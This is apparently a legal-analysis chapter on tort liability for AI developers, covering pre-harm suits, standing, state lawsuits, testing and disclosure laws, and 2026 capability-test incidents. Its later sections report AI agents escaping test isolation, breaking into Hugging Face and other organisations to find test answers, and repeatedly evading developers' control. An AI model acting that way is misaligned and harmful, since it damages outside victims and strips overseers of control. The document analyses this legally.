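Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint against the Future of Life Institute's bill. They know people will strip the safeguards from a published model, so a court would probably treat that as a change the release made possible. The developer could then almost never rely on the exception for substantial alteration. It might have to pay for an attack by somebody it had never dealt with, using a version of its model it had never seen. It would usually have no customer from whom to seek contribution. The bill's definition also counts what a model can do after fine-tuning, so another company's work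 could bring a fairly ordinary model within it.

Supporters of developer liability can answer that the developer chose to give up control of the model, that it knew what was likely to happen, and that victims might recover nothing without its money. This argument is persuasive if the model was already close to a dangerous capability when the developer published it. It is much less persuasive if somebody else spent months turning a small model into a weapon. A fair rule would not hold the developer liable in that case, even if the developer could have predicted that somebody might try.

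Industry and its allies object more broadly that liability will slow American AI development. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back both AI and the economy. Senators at the September hearing disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The White House and much of the industry prefer voluntary commitments, which Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed at the hearing because a company can stop following them whenever it likes.

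Liability could slow some releases, and it is supposed to when a release is likely to cause more harm than good. The competition argument is also weaker against a rule that applies to foreign developers selling in the United States, as the AI LEAD Act would. The industry has a better case against the bill's retroactive reach. The bill would apply to any suit filed after it becomes law, even over earlier harm, which the National Law Review says raises concerns about due process and fairness. A developer cannot buy insurance for an attack that has already happened, or go back and demand an ownership check from the customer.

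## Liability before any harm has occurred

Suppose U has not attacked the hospital or anyone else. P is selling a service that breaks into networks without checking who owns them. D's model has crossed a limit D set for itself, and D skipped a test a careful developer would have run. The hospital's head of security learns this and wants a court to act before any patients are harmed.

To win damages now, the hospital or its patients would need a court to accept three claims:

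1. D and P have already injured people by exposing them to a serious risk.
2. The court can identify the people at risk.
3. The court can put a price on the risk.

Plaintiffs who only want a court to order the developer or deployer to stop don't have to show that risk is an injury, because the order is meant to prevent one. But the court still has to know who is in danger and how likely the harm is.

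### Whether a risk is itself a harm

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposing people to risk does harm them. In her view, people have an interest in being safe as well as in not getting hurt, and a defendant who endangers them damages their interest in safety even if no injury follows. This fits how people behave, since drivers pay extra for a safer car and do not consider the money wasted if they never crash.

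Stephen Perry, another philosopher of tort law, disagreed in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995). A probability often describes how frequently something happens in a group, or how little we know, and neither is something that happens to a person. The hospital's risk is higher if we calculate it from hospitals that run outdated software than if we calculate it from all hospitals. If U has already chosen a different target, U poses no danger to this hospital, even though nobody there knows it. It is hard to see how a high calculated risk alone makes the patients worse off.

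John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that imposing a risk can wrong people even though the risk is not a material harm. On his view, it takes away safe options and so reduces their autonomy. Someone who hides a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps in it. Similarly, P's service could leave patients with no hospital that is safe from it.

Oberdiek's account seems the most convincing of the three for dangerous AI capabilities. It explains why D should not gamble with strangers' safety even if no one is hurt, without claiming that those strangers have suffered a loss. But a wrong that causes no measurable loss gives a court little to compensate, so it is a better reason for an order to stop or a penalty than for damages.

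### Why damages wait for an injury

A negligence claim requires an injury. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), Judge Benjamin Cardozo repeated an older writer's remark that "negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do". Strict liability and product liability claims also require one. So crossing a capability limit does not by itself entitle anybody to damages, however reckless the developer was.

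Practical reasons also support this rule. In the earlier example, P's service without an ownership check had a 6% yearly chance of enabling an attack, for an expected loss of $3 million. Suppose 5,000 hospitals are equally exposed and each has 1,000 patients. Each hospital's share of the expected loss is $600 a year, or 60 cents per patient. Nobody would sue individually for that amount. A class action for all five million patients would have to prove the 6% figure, with little past experience from which to estimate it.

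Paying for risk in advance would also complicate compensation after an attack. The patients of the attacked hospital would have received $600 between them and lost $50 million. If they could still sue for the whole loss, D and P would pay for both the risk and the injury it led to. If they could not, the patients would be far worse off than if they had never received the early payment.

### Medical monitoring

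Some courts make an exception for people who need medical checks after exposure to something toxic. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), chemicals from a town's landfill had contaminated the well water of 339 New Jersey residents. The state's Supreme Court upheld an award of about $8.2 million for regular medical examinations, even though the residents had not shown that they were ill. It considered how toxic the chemicals were, the extent of the exposure, how serious the possible diseases were, and whether early diagnosis would help. The court refused to compensate the residents for the increased risk of disease itself, which they had not quantified.

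In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court considered a claim by Michael Buckley, a pipefitter who had breathed asbestos dust for about an hour each working day over three years but had no symptoms. He sued under a federal law on injuries to railway workers. The Court refused him a lump sum for future medical check-ups, partly because tens of millions of people might have had some exposure to toxic substances and could bring similar claims, but it left open a more limited remedy. The ruling does not bind state courts applying their own tort law, and they have continued to disagree on such claims.

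Medical monitoring claims would suit some AI cases. If a criminal used a model to make a pathogen and released it in a railway station, passengers without symptoms could argue that they need tests. The analogy is looser if P's service entered the hospital's network and left without doing visible damage. The hospital would have to pay specialists to search for hidden ways back in, but a court might reject its claim because the loss is purely financial.

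In both examples, the exposure has already occurred. In this section's version of the case, nobody has entered the network, so the patients have had no exposure. They are like people who live near a chemical plant that has not leaked, so *Ayers* helps them very little.

### Injunctions against threatened harm

Courts can grant an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, against a harm that has not yet happened. In a well-known example, *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), SCA had state permits to run a toxic waste landfill above an abandoned mine in Illinois. Experts for the village testified that the ground could sink and that the chemicals could escape, react with each other or explode. The disaster they feared had not occurred, but the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and remove the waste. Lawyers call this a claim for anticipated,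 or prospective, nuisance.

The court required a high probability of harm. Justice Ryan, who agreed with the result, thought the required probability should fall as the possible harm becomes more severe. His view is attractive for catastrophic AI risks, because a court that waits until a disaster is probable may act too late. But a plaintiff could easily abuse it by imagining a disaster large enough to justify stopping almost anything, so a court would need some evidence of both the probability and the size of the harm.

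How easily an order can be defended depends heavily on what the plaintiff requests. In the earlier example, the ownership check prevented more harm than it cost, while removing the model's ability to attack networks would have destroyed far more value than it saved. An order to add the check is therefore much easier to defend than an order to shut the service down.

Even the narrow order would be difficult to get. The residents of Wilsonville could point to a landfill beside their homes, but the hospital would have to show that one of P's customers is likely to attack *this* hospital. P would reply that no customer has threatened it. The hospital would have a much better case with evidence that the service was already scanning its network.

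An injunction can work against open-weight models only before their release, since D cannot recall the copies afterwards.

### Standing to sue over AI risk

In September 2026, AI executives' increasingly alarming statements about their own technology led lawyers to consider whether anyone could sue to stop it before a disaster. The attorneys' answer was "not so fast", according to the headline of the Law360 article *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* (Kang, 2026). One reason for caution is that federal courts already required a plaintiff to have standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the dispute.

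Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, failed to establish this when he represented himself against OpenAI. He wanted an order keeping its products out of the state until it could show it had comprehensive safety measures. His Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, argued that OpenAI had deliberately removed protections it once considered essential. He sued for public nuisance, defective design, failure to warn and negligent design, and also relied on a duty under Hawaii's constitution to protect natural resources.

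The federal district court dismissed the suit in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) without deciding whether OpenAI's products were dangerous. To have standing, Hunt needed an actual or imminent injury that affected him personally, that OpenAI's conduct had caused, and that a court could remedy. He failed for several reasons:

- His complaint described what AI "could" or "may" do to jobs, tourism and Hawaiian culture, which the court considered too speculative.
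- The risks he described applied to everybody in Hawaii. His expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake.
- Other companies with similar systems could continue operating in Hawaii, so an order against OpenAI alone would not remove the danger.

The judge cited *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a California federal court told plaintiffs they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". She let Hunt amend every claim except the natural resources claim, which applies only to government bodies. The following month, OpenAI was still arguing that possible future harms were not an injury (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025).

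Many of the harms alleged in *Hunt* were general social changes, so the case is a poor test of a claim about a specific dangerous capability. A hospital that could show a hacking service was attacking others with the same software could allege a more personal and imminent injury. The judge in *Hunt* also relied on a Supreme Court phrase requiring harm to be "certainly impending". In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Court said that a "substantial risk" can also be enough, which would help the hospital.

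Damages are harder to get than an injunction because of *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, but had not sent reports about the other 6,332 to anybody during the period at issue. The Supreme Court held that the 6,332 could not claim damages for the false alerts, because the risk that somebody would see the alerts had not materialised. It accepted that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can support a claim for an injunction.

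The hospital's patients are in much the same position as those 6,332 people, because the service could injure them but has not. They might say that the danger has caused them severe anxiety, and the Supreme Court left open whether emotional harm from knowing about a risk could be enough. State tort law would still limit claims for anxiety alone.

### The November suit in California

These limits on standing come from the federal Constitution, so state courts do not have to follow them. That may be one reason four nonprofits chose a state court in San Francisco when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI on 12 November 2026. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an order that bars each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. The order would also stop work on systems that continuously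 improve themselves without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. They allege that the companies have violated state policies on developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. According to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, they believe the law allows a court to act without waiting for mass casualties.

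The law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* reports the groups' claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. That could be enough in California, whose Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The argument would be much weaker in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose something.

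The choice of defendants also deals with part of the problem in *Hunt*, because an order would cover five of the largest American developers instead of one. It would not cover Chinese developers or open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

The nonprofits have a good answer if the companies say victims can claim damages later. Athrappully reports that the complaint cites a securities filing in which Anthropic said even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If nobody could pay the damages, the right to sue for them would not be an adequate substitute for prevention.

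The weakest part of the case is the breadth of the order. It would stop improvements in translation or medical diagnosis as well as hacking, since "more capable" does not refer to any dangerous ability. The companies can also cite *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which California's Supreme Court held that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to condemn what the legislature has clearly permitted. The state's Senate Bill 53 requires disclosure from frontier developers but does not forbid new models. The nonprofits would reply that requiring a company to disclose a risk does not permit the company to create it. They would probably do better to seek a narrower order, such as one barring internet access for agents until the companies can contain them.

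### Florida's suit and public nuisance

A state can act for the public without proving that it is itself in danger. It can bring a claim for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as public health or safety. It can also enforce its consumer protection laws.

Florida used both when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* describes an 83-page complaint with ten counts, including negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation, and public nuisance. The state wants civil penalties and, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a finding that marketing and distributing ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance.

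OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that a count about children's data raised a question of federal law. By mid-September a federal judge had sent it back to state court, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction. The orders it wants include bans on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and on developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and that governments should help set safety standards. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request in late October without mentioning a ruling.

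Much of Florida's suit concerns harm that the state says has already happened, including suicides and the shooting at Florida State University. The motion against new models instead seeks to control systems that nobody has used yet. It cites the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their limits. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, reports the state's argument that it does not have to prove irreparable harm, which private plaintiffs usually must prove to get a temporary injunction. Even if the court agrees, Florida will still have to connect those incidents to future models and explain why a state judge should supervise development in California.

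American courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends to products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay into a fund to remove the paint, without anyone having to prove that it had poisoned a particular child in each house. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021. It refused to extend public nuisance to making and selling lawful products, partly because the company did not control the drugs after it sold them.

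OpenAI controls ChatGPT after release, so the Oklahoma court's reasoning about control is less useful to a developer that hosts its own model. Plaintiffs can also point to New Mexico's suit against Meta, which Tom's Hardware reports led to a $567 million order to abate a public nuisance. But the paint in *ConAgra* was already on the walls. A model still in development is a less certain danger, and a court might decide that it has not yet interfered with any public right.

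Florida has not sued any companies that build on OpenAI's models, but a state could bring similar claims against a deployer like P. The National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) warns such companies that they may be less protected than they think.

### Failing to test

Most American courts do not recognise failure to test as a separate tort. They treat it as part of a claim that the product had a defective design or lacked a warning. Skipping a safety test is therefore a weaker basis for liability before harm than it might seem, even though D's failure is complete as soon as it releases the model.

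A federal court in Minnesota gave the main reason for rejecting a separate failure-to-test claim in *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle* (1989), a case about a contraceptive device. Failing to test a product cannot injure anybody on its own. The injury happens because the manufacturer then sells a product that is badly designed, badly made or lacks a proper warning. Pennsylvania's courts also rejected a separate failure-to-test claim in *Viguers v. Philip Morris* (2003).

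In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), the plaintiff wanted to hold a breast implant manufacturer liable for not running long-term tests, but nobody knew what those tests would have found. A California appeal court called liability on that basis "beyond the pale" of the state's tort law. A plaintiff who sued an AI developer for skipping a test for dangerous biological capabilities would face the same problem of proof, although it is often possible to run an AI test later on a saved copy of the model.

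Kansas law is more favourable to plaintiffs because it requires manufacturers to test their products in proportion to the dangers. In *Burton v. R.J. Reynolds* (2005), a federal appeals court applying that law upheld a smoker's verdict for failure to test as well as failure to warn. The difference matters less in practice because many courts in warning cases already assume that a manufacturer knows what reasonable testing would have revealed, so D could not defend itself by saying that it never tested.

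Burton had already suffered serious disease, so even his case does not support a claim for a skipped test that has hurt nobody. Consumer protection law comes closer to supporting one. The Florida Attorney General (2026) lists offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" as an unfair practice in its own right. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before that release, and cut months of necessary testing to one week. The state alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

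The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total will depend on how a court counts violations. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the jury found 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. The same number at Florida's maximum would cost OpenAI $750 million. The state must still show that the practice was unfair, and one of the tests it cites is whether consumers suffered a substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid. Florida says they did. A state with no injured consumers would have a harder case, even if the developer had done no testing.

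### Laws that require testing and disclosure

A legislature can avoid these difficulties by legally requiring the test or report. Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but considers this kind of regulation urgent. He worries that fear of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating risks, and wants public officials or neutral experts to make sure developers do so.

| Law | Main duties | Who bears them | Maximum penalty | Start |
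|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 101 | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ computing operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
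| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with most incident reports due within 72 hours | Large frontier developers | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 also concerns testing and disclosure by frontier developers.

Only the EU law in the table directly requires developers to evaluate their models. SB 53 achieves a similar result indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and then to do what they have published. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage, through means such as biological weapons or cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight.

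This gives a developer's own threshold some of the legal force it lacks in tort. Suppose D's framework promises to test every model for the ability to attack hospitals and to restrict any model that has it. If D skips the test, or finds the ability and ignores it, California can seek a penalty without waiting for U. D does not violate the law by crossing the threshold if it follows its framework. D can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so it has some incentive to promise less.

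A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

If D has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the EU could fine it up to €60 million, whereas the penalty for a single violation in California would be at most $1 million. If the test costs $5 million, D would therefore save money in California by skipping it, unless doing so led to several penalties, a lawsuit or bad publicity.

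None of these duties would normally apply to P. Its revenue is far too small for the main American duties, and fine-tuning on the scale of the earlier example would not make it the provider of a new model under the EU guidelines. That leaves a gap, because the missing ownership check is P's mistake and D's tests might never reveal it. Deployers of high-risk systems can have other EU duties, but these do not require P to evaluate D's model.

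The patients cannot sue for damages under any of the three laws. Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, New York's Attorney General enforces the RAISE Act, and the European Commission fines providers of general-purpose models. The EU Act lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain about its provider to the Commission's AI Office. P could therefore report D for skipping an evaluation, but P would not receive the money from any fine.

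California's Unfair Competition Law could give private plaintiffs a way to sue over violations of SB 53. It lets plaintiffs who have lost money or property base a claim on a violation of another statute, sometimes even if that statute gives them no right to sue. California's Supreme Court confirmed this in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). If D broke its own published framework, a business that lost money as a result could try to sue for an injunction or the return of money, but not for damages. D would argue that the legislature wanted only the Attorney General to enforce SB 53.

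### False statements about test results

A developer that lies about its tests can be liable even if its model never hurts anybody. Suppose it tells a customer that the model refused every request in testing to help with an unauthorised attack, when it actually helped with one in five. The customer pays $2 million for a year's access but would have paid only $1.5 million if it had known. The customer has already lost $500,000 by overpaying, so it does not need to persuade a court that risk is an injury. It could sue for misrepresentation, or for breach of contract if the statement was part of their agreement.

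Consumers can use the same reasoning. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), California's Supreme Court allowed a suit by people who had bought locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A.", although there was nothing wrong with the locks. The buyers had lost money because they would not have bought the locks without the label. Subscribers who chose D's chatbot because of a false safety claim could make a similar argument. The hospital's patients could not, since they bought nothing and probably never saw the claim.

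Public authorities can act against misleading safety claims without a disappointed customer. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The injunction Florida has requested would also stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and reliability. It is much easier to prove false a claim that a model passed a particular test than a vague promise to take safety seriously. Developers could respond by publishing fewer details, but SB 53 limits that option by requiring the largest ones to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.

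## Capability tests that injure outsiders

A capability test can harm people outside the organisation that runs it. The victims then don't have to argue that exposure to a risk counts as an injury, and ordinary tort law applies even if the developer never releases the model. Several tests harmed outsiders in 2026.

### The 2026 incidents

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that models it had built carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

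According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, but did not say how much this cost. OpenAI later found that its models had also used four accounts on four other online services during the attack, including two that they used only to read data.

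Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Incidents also occurred in tests of Meta and Google models involving an outside contractor, Irregular. Runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reached a real software maintainer. The organisation running a test may therefore be the developer, a private contractor or a government, which affects whom the victims can sue.

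### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

The first lawsuit over the July attack came from a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), not from Hugging Face. LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, and is not asking for damages. Like the non-profits that sued five developers in November, LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the problem. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

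LASST also has to show that OpenAI broke another law. It cites California's computer-intrusion statute, which covers people who *knowingly* access a computer without permission. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the models to attack Hugging Face. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST tries to meet the knowledge requirement by alleging both that the agents themselves acted knowingly and that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind.

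The first allegation has some support, because one agent wrote during the attack that its actions were "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that, a court might well treat the company as knowing it too. But the law generally treats a program as a tool, and it is unclear whether a tool's written reasoning can count as its owner's knowledge. A recent California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own, but it does not prove that OpenAI knew anything.

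The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has the same difficulty. It would otherwise help Hugging Face, because a victim whose losses reach $5,000 in a year can recover the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring its systems. But the Act mainly targets intentional access, and it expressly rules out civil claims for negligently designed software. A company that carelessly lets an agent escape may therefore not be liable under it.

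California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case against OpenAI on 16 November. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company's conduct a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from practices he considers risky. In the complaint, he accuses the company of the "known testing of a dangerous product without oversight", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

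*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. One incident in the complaint is a June intrusion into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI replies that it has found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack and that every major AI lab faces the same challenge. A court could infer little about carelessness in July from the total alone. It would need to know how many of the incidents came earlier and how many reached somebody else's computers.

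None of the companies that OpenAI's models broke into appears to have sued it for damages. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that California's suit could still produce a fuller account of what happened, because OpenAI would have to disclose evidence. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, and 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records.

### Who is the deployer in a test?

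When OpenAI tests its own model, it is the developer, the deployer and the user, because it trains the model, runs it and gives it the task.

A contractor that runs the test on its own computers is closer to a deployer. It chooses the task and controls what the model can reach, while the developer supplies the model and often decides which safeguards to switch off. If the contractor only designs the test and the developer runs it, the developer controls the model's connection to the outside world and is more responsible for containing it. A government institute can play either role. Courts should therefore look at who controlled the test environment, whatever the contract calls each party.

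Product liability rarely helps the victims, because a company testing its own prototype has not distributed it commercially. Ramakrishnan sees a similar gap when a developer gives selected outsiders private access to a model. A developer that hires a contractor to test its model is buying a service, so the arrangement is hard to describe as a sale of the model. Product liability could apply if a paying customer had the model tested, since the developer would already have supplied it commercially.

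### Care in isolating the test

Negligence fits these cases better, and it is easier to apply here than when a criminal misuses a released model. No user has chosen to commit a crime, so the developer cannot argue that someone else's crime broke the chain of causation. The Florida anthrax case is also a close precedent. The court held that laboratories must protect the public from the theft of dangerous materials. An organisation that runs a hacking model with reduced safeguards creates a similar danger, and the model can escape even if nobody steals it.

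The harder issue is usually whether the organisation was careless. In OpenAI's case, much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests.
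- On 8 July, the day it finished rebuilding the service, agents regained access to the internet. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days.
- On 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier.

OpenAI says the people leading the July response did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May. This is a weak defence in a negligence case, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. A careful company would also make sure that such a warning reached whoever decides whether to restart the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

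OpenAI has a better defense against the complaint that it ran the test without its usual safeguards. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, and filters that block hacking would have prevented that. A court could accept this reason and still find that a test without filters needs much stronger isolation and monitoring.

The choice of tasks is more debatable. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. LASST criticises OpenAI for giving agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. But a test of new abilities needs some tasks that earlier models failed, so removing them all would defeat much of its purpose. It would be more reasonable to let an agent give up, or to stop a run that goes a long time without progress.

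In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, trial consultant Jorge Monroy expects jurors to be unsympathetic to developers that say they were surprised. He warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. That judgment becomes fairer with each incident. After July 2026, any developer testing a model for hacking ability would struggle to say that it had no reason to expect an escape.

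Hugging Face might not win much money even in a clear case of carelessness, because its known losses are mostly the purely financial cost of investigating and recovering from the intrusion. The wider duty of care that Ramakrishnan proposes would help it.

### Choosing and instructing a contractor

A company that hires an independent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's carelessness, but it can still be liable for its own. If a developer picks a testing firm with no experience of containing dangerous models, or tells the firm that a network is disconnected when it is not, the victims can sue the developer for that mistake.

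American courts also make an exception for work with a special danger that the hirer knows about. Under section 427 of the Restatement (Second), the hirer is liable for physical harm if the contractor fails to take reasonable precautions against that danger, even if the hirer chose the contractor well. Demolition next to an occupied building is a typical example. Testing a model's ability to attack networks seems to qualify, because the risk of reaching a real network is part of the work. Without this exception, a developer could pass its most dangerous tests to a small firm with few assets and leave victims with nobody able to pay.

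The contractor is also liable for its own carelessness. If it was supposed to isolate the test and did not, it cannot defend itself by saying somebody else built the model.

### The rocket test

A model may escape even if the organisation testing it took every reasonable precaution. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk from AI agents. The closest precedent for holding the tester liable even if it was not negligent is *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion Co* (1967), a California Court of Appeal decision.

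In May 1962, Lockheed test-fired a rocket motor for the US Air Force in a valley in Riverside County. It was reputedly the largest solid-fuel motor fired until then. The land Lockheed had acquired for its tests, about 9,100 acres, surrounded the Smiths' 160-acre ranch on three sides. The Smiths were worried about their well and asked Lockheed not to go ahead. Lockheed's lawyer told them that the tests could not stop and that the company would pay for any damage.

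The motor burned for 132 seconds. Eighty minutes later the well water turned muddy, and a contractor found that the well's casing had sheared underground. The Smiths' appraiser valued the ranch at $206,000 with the well and $60,000 without a water supply.

The trial judge threw out the case before it reached the jury. The appeal court agreed that the Smiths had not proved negligence. They had no evidence of what prudent rocket engineers would have done differently, and the court refused to infer carelessness from the accident itself, because nobody had enough experience of such tests to say that damage usually meant a mistake. But the court ordered a new trial on both negligence and strict liability. It found that the judge had wrongly excluded some of the Smiths' expert evidence on negligence, and it ruled that the test was dangerous enough for strict liability.

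The court reasoned that firing a motor of this size was uncommon, and that Lockheed's purchase of so much land showed it knew the risk would remain even if it was careful. The court thought a business should bear such losses because it could spread them, while an innocent neighbour could not.

This precedent is more useful against an AI developer than most cases on dangerous products, because a developer running a test is using its model, not supplying it to someone else. The risk also doesn't depend on a criminal's actions. Only a few organisations test the most capable models for their ability to attack networks, so the activity is probably uncommon.

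The main weakness in the analogy is that Lockheed could not fire the motor without shaking the ground, while a developer can run many tests on computers with no connection to any outside network. If such isolation is practical, reasonable care removes most of the risk and a court should apply negligence. Full isolation might sometimes be too expensive or make the test useless, in which case reasonable care would not require it. The remaining risk would then support strict liability, much as in *Smith*. A developer that answers a negligence claim by arguing that it could not sensibly have disconnected the test may therefore strengthen the victims' strict liability claim.

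Lockheed also argued that its site was too remote for strict liability. The court accepted that strict liability might not apply to blasting in an isolated place, but noted that the company knew about the ranch next door. A test environment with a route to the internet is not remote from anyone, even if few people know it exists.

The kind of loss matters too, because strict liability for dangerous activities covers physical harm. The Smiths lost a well, which is physical property, while Hugging Face lost control of data and credentials. *Smith* would therefore help a hospital's injured patients far more than it would help Hugging Face.

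The court's refusal to infer negligence also shows how hard it is for victims of a new kind of test to prove it. Hugging Face has unusually good evidence because OpenAI published so much, but other victims may know only that a model attacked them. Ramakrishnan would let a jury hear such a case without further proof of carelessness if the model did something closely resembling an intentional tort or a crime. This seems a reasonable middle course for test accidents, because the tester has nearly all the information about what went wrong and could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

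### When a government runs the test

The Air Force owned the motor in *Smith*, but the Smiths sued only Lockheed. The court assumed that they could not have sued the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the federal government for many torts, because courts had read it as excluding liability without fault. *In Re Bomb Disaster at Roseville, Cal., on April 28* (1977) quotes an earlier ruling to the same effect. The US Supreme Court confirmed this reading in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from a military plane's sonic boom.

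A victim of an American government test would therefore have to prove negligence. Even then, the Act protects decisions that involve policy judgement. That protection would probably cover a decision to test models for hacking ability, but an official who carelessly connected the test to the wrong network would have a much weaker claim to it.

British law lets people sue the government for its employees' carelessness much as they could sue a private employer, so someone the AI Security Institute injured could sue in Britain. A suit in an American court would be less likely to succeed. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court held that a man in Maryland could not sue the Ethiopian government for allegedly putting spyware on his computer, because part of the wrongdoing had happened abroad.

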